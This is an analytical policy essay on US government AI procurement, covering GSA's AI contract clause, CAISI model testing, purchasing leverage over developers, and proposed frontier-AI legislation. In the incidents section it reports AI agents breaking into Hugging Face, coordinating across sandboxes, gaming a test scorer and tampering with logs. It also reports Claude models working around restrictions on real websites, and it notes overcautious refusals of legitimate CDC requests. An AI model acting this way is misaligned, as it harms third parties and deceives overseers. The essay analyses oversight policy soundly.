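GSA wrote a standard contract clause for AI in 2026, after two rounds of public comment. The first draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden vendors' safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The Pentagon had demanded almost the same wording from Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA pulled back from that license in its June draft.

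GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which let purchasing officers use it immediately. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and officers may also add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule contracts on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rulemaking will follow, but GSA had not announced any dates by early October.

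The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and which handles government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describe several duties that concern a model's behavior:

- **Accuracy.** The vendor must make reasonable efforts to design and train the model to give accurate, objective answers to factual questions.
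- **Testing.** The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors. The vendor must make its best efforts to provide tools for testing the system as the agency's staff actually use it.
- **Changes.** The vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or weakens safety guardrails. The report must explain how the vendor evaluated the change and what negative effects it found.
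- **Replacements.** Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old. The trial should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- **Agents.** The vendor must supply a summary of the steps an agent took and the sources it retrieved, as far as the system records them.

These terms give agencies much more information about a model than FedRAMP does, though some of it will arrive late. Suppose a vendor updates its chatbot on June 1 and discovers on June 20 that the new version is easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards. The vendor has until June 27 to report the problem, and by then the agency will have used the weaker version for almost four weeks.

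Someone reading the records of agents' actions could find that an agent had opened a file it had no reason to open. But if a product cannot produce these records when the government signs the contract, the vendor only has to make its best efforts to add the feature and offer an interim substitute. The clause gives the government the right to test models but does not require it to, and an agency without AI specialists may never do so. The government can also suspend a model at any time.

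The government could use its testing rights for political purposes too. The final clause dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles", but vendors must still supply related documentation and test methods on request. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that people could interpret "ideological" very differently and that officials might use the label to reject a vendor (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

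### CAISI's tests of new models

CAISI, which also tested DeepSeek's models, does the government's main public work on dangerous AI capabilities. Its agreements with developers let it evaluate models before and after public release, according to NIST. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include testing in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and have since updated them (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

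By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Participation was voluntary, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), although every major American frontier developer had agreed to take part.

Neither M-25-21 nor M-26-04 requires an agency to obtain CAISI's test results. FedRAMP's criteria for prioritizing chatbots do not mention CAISI, and published accounts of GSA's clause do not mention a CAISI test. Under these rules, an agency could buy a model that CAISI had never tested, or one that had done badly on its tests. Even if an agency wanted to consider the results, its purchasing staff might lack the clearance to read a classified report.

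In May, Axios noted reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance for new models. Such a rule could affect every customer, depending on its terms, whereas purchasing rules affect only what the government buys.

### Two incidents that approval did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their team spent six days at OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel, although OpenAI ran them in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the entire test. They then spent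 days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

That month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

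Government authorization covered none of this, because the companies were running the models in their own tests and internal work. FedRAMP had authorized ChatGPT Enterprise about ten weeks before the Hugging Face incident, but it had assessed the service OpenAI sells to agencies, not OpenAI's experiments. GSA's clause was not yet in force, and it excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally. CAISI comes closest because it tests unreleased models, but evaluating a model does not include supervising how its developer runs it.

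An agency reviews AI products to protect itself as a customer. The review doesn't protect its public website from a model that another organization is running, so the agencies whose sites Claude reached were exposed whether or not they had bought Claude.

The incidents are weak evidence about how approved products behave in government. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills, with tools that an office chatbot lacks. But a review that starts when a vendor applies to sell a product will miss harm that occurs during development. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

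### Should a security program judge a model's behavior?

There is a good case for leaving these questions out of FedRAMP. The program could not finish examining the encryption in Microsoft's GCC High, and testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes different expertise. CAISI has specialists and classified facilities for testing dangerous capabilities. FedRAMP is useful mainly because agencies can share its results. A data center's encryption works the same way for every customer, but a model good enough for meeting notes may not be good enough for medical files. Officials who know the work can better judge whether a model is good enough for it. If FedRAMP added both kinds of test to its review, agencies might again wait years for a product.

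This division of labor works only if someone does each part. Agencies must review the security of every system but must test reliability only for high-impact uses, and CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. An official who sees ChatGPT on FedRAMP's list may wrongly assume that someone has checked the model as well as the hosting.

Agents also make it harder to separate security from model behavior. If a hidden instruction makes an agent forward a confidential file, the agency has a data breach even though every password and encryption control worked. In CAISI's DeepSeek tests, models differed widely in how often they followed such instructions, so a security assessor could reasonably ask for the results of hijacking tests before approving an agent. The Senate has so far not authorized agents for its data, which limits the possible harm without any test of the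 model.

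## Can government purchasing make frontier AI developers act more safely?

Governments wrote most of their bans and approval rules to protect themselves as customers. Some people hope public purchasing could also protect everyone else by pushing developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to build and test their models more carefully.

For example, agencies could refuse to buy any model until CAISI, the government's AI testing center, had measured how easily attackers can hijack it and the developer had fixed any serious weakness. Four things would have to happen for the public to benefit:

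1. **Demand.** Officials ask for the test and define a serious weakness. This fails if they don't want the safeguard or can't describe it precisely enough for a contract.
2. **Price.** The developer decides that the sale is worth the cost of the test, the repairs and any delay. This fails if the government buys too little.
3. **Spread.** The developer fixes the model that all its customers use. This fails if a separate version for government is cheaper.
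4. **Checking.** Somebody confirms that the fix works and stays in place. This fails if the only evidence is the developer's word.

The major American developers already let CAISI test their models voluntarily, so making that testing a condition of government purchases would require little change from them. It could still discourage a company from pulling out later. Whether developers would accept a harder demand, such as holding back a profitable model for months, would depend much more on how much the government's business is worth to them.

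### What is the government's business worth?

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter if spread evenly. The company grew so fast that this sum soon mattered very little:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $4.7 billion | 0.5% |
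| Second quarter of 2026 | About $11.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15% |

The 2025 figure and the $17 billion come from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The other two figures follow from its growth rates, which were about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third.

Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a safety condition delayed a new model by two weeks and reduced sales by 1 percent during that time, the company would lose about $26 million, more than the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a quarter.

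The agreement was only part of Anthropic's government business. If all of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees had a Claude license at the list price of $60 a month, Anthropic would earn $630 million a quarter, or 3.7 percent of its revenue. This is a generous upper estimate because agencies divide their business among several vendors and get large discounts, although heavy use of AI agents could raise their bills.

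Revenue probably understates the government's influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold agencies their chatbots for a dollar or less, so they evidently wanted something other than immediate income, such as later sales or a good reputation with other cautious customers. A developer may also want to stay on good terms with a government that could soon regulate it.

A government has far more leverage if it can also stop its contractors from dealing with a company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried this against Anthropic in February 2026, and the company forecast that the full ban would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" that year. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Hegseth had no statutory authority to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but Congress could create such a power, as it did for Huawei equipment.

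Even that much leverage may not be enough. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the ban, but the company kept its two limits on military use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had argued that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company.

### What green buildings suggest about spillover

Public purchasing has changed private behavior in at least one other market. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) found that private developers adopted LEED, an environmental building standard, more often in California cities that required it for their own new buildings, even though the rules did not bind private developers.

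Simcoe and Toffel had data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities with green policies were larger, richer and better educated than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared 26 cities that had green policies with 180 cities of similar size where a similar share of drivers owned a Toyota Prius, a rough sign of local environmental tastes.

Cities with a policy gained about 2.1 extra private LEED registrations for each year the policy had been in place. The average city in the comparison had 7.4 registrations over the whole period, and the economists describe the effect as a 30 percent increase. Neighboring cities without a policy saw a 12 percent increase.

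The result for the cities that adopted a policy is less certain than it looks. When Simcoe and Toffel followed cities before and after adoption, the effect was statistically significant only in neighboring cities. Matching also can't account for every other difference between the cities.

Their explanation is that LEED adoption had stalled because architects and builders had little reason to learn the standard until clients wanted it, and clients hesitated to ask for it until enough professionals knew how to meet it. A city that adopted LEED for its own buildings gave those professionals a guaranteed first customer. The number of accredited professionals grew by about 22 percent in cities with such a policy, though this estimate is statistically weaker. Those professionals could then work for private clients across the region.

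Independent evaluators, who test AI models for danger, could benefit in a similar way. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for these evaluators and ensure they have enough funding and access to models. If agencies had to pay for an outside evaluation before using a model for important decisions, evaluators would have steady work, and banks or hospitals could hire them too. For this to work, the government would have to be an important customer of the evaluators, which is much easier than being an important customer of OpenAI or Anthropic.

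The comparison with AI is otherwise weak. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where the government buys a small share of the product, where buyers gain little directly, or where standards and technology are already mature. Federal, state and local governments account for 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Owners of LEED buildings gained directly because they could charge 3 to 5 percent more rent. Businesses might similarly pay more for an AI agent that resists hijacking. But few would pay extra to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the likely victims are other people.

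The study also measured LEED registrations rather than energy saved. A safety certificate for AI could become popular without making models much safer, especially if developers trained their models to pass its tests.

### Which demands would reach every customer?

An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that state and local governments could influence the AI market by buying together. One of its reasons is that "firms cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions". However, Microsoft's government clouds and Anthropic's Claude Gov are separate products for government customers.

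Government requirements are more likely to benefit other customers when they apply to the underlying model. Training a frontier model is so expensive that most government editions use the same model as the commercial product. A requirement about how the developer trains or tests its models could therefore benefit every customer, whereas a requirement about where data is stored leads to a separate cloud. Developers can still make exceptions at the end of training, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude Gov to refuse less.

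American states would have much more influence over frontier developers if they bought together. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed more than 600 state contracts from 2023 and found a median value of about $1 million. A frontier developer is unlikely to change how it trains a model for a contract of that size.

### The secure-software pledge

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the US government's cybersecurity framework became a "de facto standard" around the world because the government is a major customer. CSET says members of Congress and industry leaders have cited this as a model for AI risk management. The framework did spread widely, but companies may also have adopted it because it was useful, or because their insurers and private customers expected it.

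The government tried more directly to change how companies develop software. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered stronger security for software that agencies buy. OMB followed in September 2022 with a requirement for vendors, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Vendors had to sign CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, stating that they followed specific secure development practices.

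This design avoided the problem of separate government editions. A software company usually writes and checks a program once for all its customers, so if the form led it to check its code more carefully, private customers would benefit too.

The government took more than three years after Biden's order to put the rule into practice. CISA published the final form on March 11, 2024. Agencies had to start collecting it for critical software on June 8 and for other covered software about three months later, according to Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*

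OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, less than 20 months after the first deadline. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs, and did not address insecure hardware. The memo cites no evaluation of the policy.

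Steve Lipner, who wrote the history of the Orange Book, runs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that his group had not found the attestation form especially burdensome. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework, when any company with a mature security program would almost certainly follow all of them.

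If Lipner is right, the form put little burden on careful companies and didn't much change how they worked. Careless companies had to improve, make a false statement or give up the sale. OMB gave no figures on how many did each, so nobody can tell from its memo whether the policy made software safer.

The requirement was also easy to cancel because it depended on OMB memos. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write it into the government's purchasing regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Agencies may still ask for the form, but Morrison Foerster expects this approach to create more uncertainty for vendors (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). An agency acting alone also has less influence over vendors than the whole government does.

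A safety pledge for AI could have the same weaknesses. If it took three years to introduce, developers would have replaced their models several times before the first deadline, and a new administration could cancel it before anyone had measured its effect.

### Can buyers judge safety?

Some supporters of purchasing conditions doubt that governments are ready to enforce them. The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector, because a badly written contract can lock in secrecy and weak accountability for years. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, also supports using public purchasing but warns that current procedures are not good enough to vet sophisticated technology. The requirements that agencies publish when they invite offers from companies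 don't set adequate standards for AI.

Purchasing officers could rely on CAISI's expertise instead of judging models themselves. But if a bad test result could cost a developer its government sales, the developer would have more reason to train its models specifically to pass the tests, or to stop submitting them voluntarily. Congress could make the tests mandatory, but that would be regulation rather than a purchasing condition.

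A tester can also learn only some things from the model itself. CAISI can measure how often a model obeys hidden instructions by giving it thousands of them. But someone has to inspect the company to find out whether it guards its model's weights well or lets an untested model run on its own systems.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have roughly the same access as an employee. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this kind of monitoring to the oversight of banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that it will do much by itself, arguing that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Losing a government contract is also a penalty, but a mild one if the contract is worth 0.15 percent of revenue.

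### When the government wants fewer limits

Purchasing power makes AI safer only if the officials who use it want safer AI. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used it against the company's safety limits. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. When several companies sell similar models, a buyer who dislikes one company's limits can go to another.

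The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause would have extended the Pentagon's demand to the rest of the government. Under the draft, according to Baker Botts, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's own policies. Jacobin's *Trump’s Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* (2026) described the draft in March, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

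The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the General Services Administration's (GSA) draft clause would require companies to disable safeguards they considered necessary. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told MeriTalk that the requirements would "make AI tools less safe" because systems would have to respond regardless of the risk. The draft could also have made vendors pay to remove a system that violated its "unbiased AI principles". GSA later narrowed the clause.

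Agencies have good reasons to object to some refusals. Claude sometimes refused requests from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, who have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. A narrow clause could require vendors to offer trained specialists a version that refuses less, but the GSA draft would have overridden vendors' policies for every kind of user.

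A different administration could write conditions that favor safety, but agencies have less incentive to seek safety than capability. An agency benefits directly from a more capable model with fewer limits, but if it pays for tests to stop the model from helping terrorists, most of the benefit goes to people outside the agency. Agencies had a similar reason to wait for others to sponsor cloud services for FedRAMP.

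The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic makes it riskier for vendors to set their own limits, because even open and well-meant limits can now lead to a supply chain risk designation. This gives vendors that want defense business a reason to write looser usage policies.

### Would a law work better?

Amodei has long hoped that competition could spread good safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When new employees tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it, and customers sometimes have the same effect. An agency could do this too, by telling losing bidders that it had picked a rival because of its safety testing.

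But Amodei doesn't think competition is enough. Even if most companies behave safely, he warns, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A purchasing condition can't stop that company if it is willing to give up government sales. Amodei therefore wants a law with five elements:

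- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test every frontier model.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
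- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

| | Purchasing condition | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that want government business | All frontier developers |
| What a company risks by refusing | Lost sales | The government could block its releases and training |
| Models used only inside a company | Usually not covered | Covered |
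| Who can change it | Often OMB or GSA | Congress |

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

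Sacks is right that fixed costs favor large companies, but purchasing rules impose fixed costs too. Some small vendors spent millions of dollars on FedRAMP, a cost that a large company can spread over many more customers. Amodei's principles are also about frontier models, which only a few wealthy companies can build, so a carefully written law could exempt most small models.

The harder problem is deciding which models the law should cover. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting these models would leave that danger unaddressed, but covering them would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

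Amodei has an obvious interest in how Congress writes the rules. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be fully aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. But the proposed law would also let the government block Anthropic's models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei writes that companies should still be liable under the law for harm they cause through carelessness, and that most state laws should be free to go further than the federal one. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on both points.

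Congress has not passed such a law. The major laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Stanton reported that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Purchasing conditions face the same obstacle because the president's appointees run OMB and GSA. Congress could write a condition into a spending or defense bill, but the president could veto that too.

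### Models that are never sold

Agencies can't refuse to buy some of the most capable models, because developers keep them for their own use and don't sell them. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, according to Axios reporting cited by VandeHei and Allen. In late November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards.

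The government could instead set conditions on how its suppliers behave, as Part B of Section 889 does for their use of Huawei equipment. A similar rule could exclude any AI developer that used a new model internally before outsiders had tested it. Agencies would need a way to detect such use, and a developer could choose to give up government business rather than wait for the tests.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests changing Amodei's waiting period so that a company would have to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Customers, including government agencies, could then find problems that the developer had missed. But if the employees Axios described are right, some models are too dangerous to release. Under Patel's rule, a company with such a model would have to release it anyway or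 stop using it to build the next one. Amodei's version would let the company keep the model private but also let the government block its internal use.
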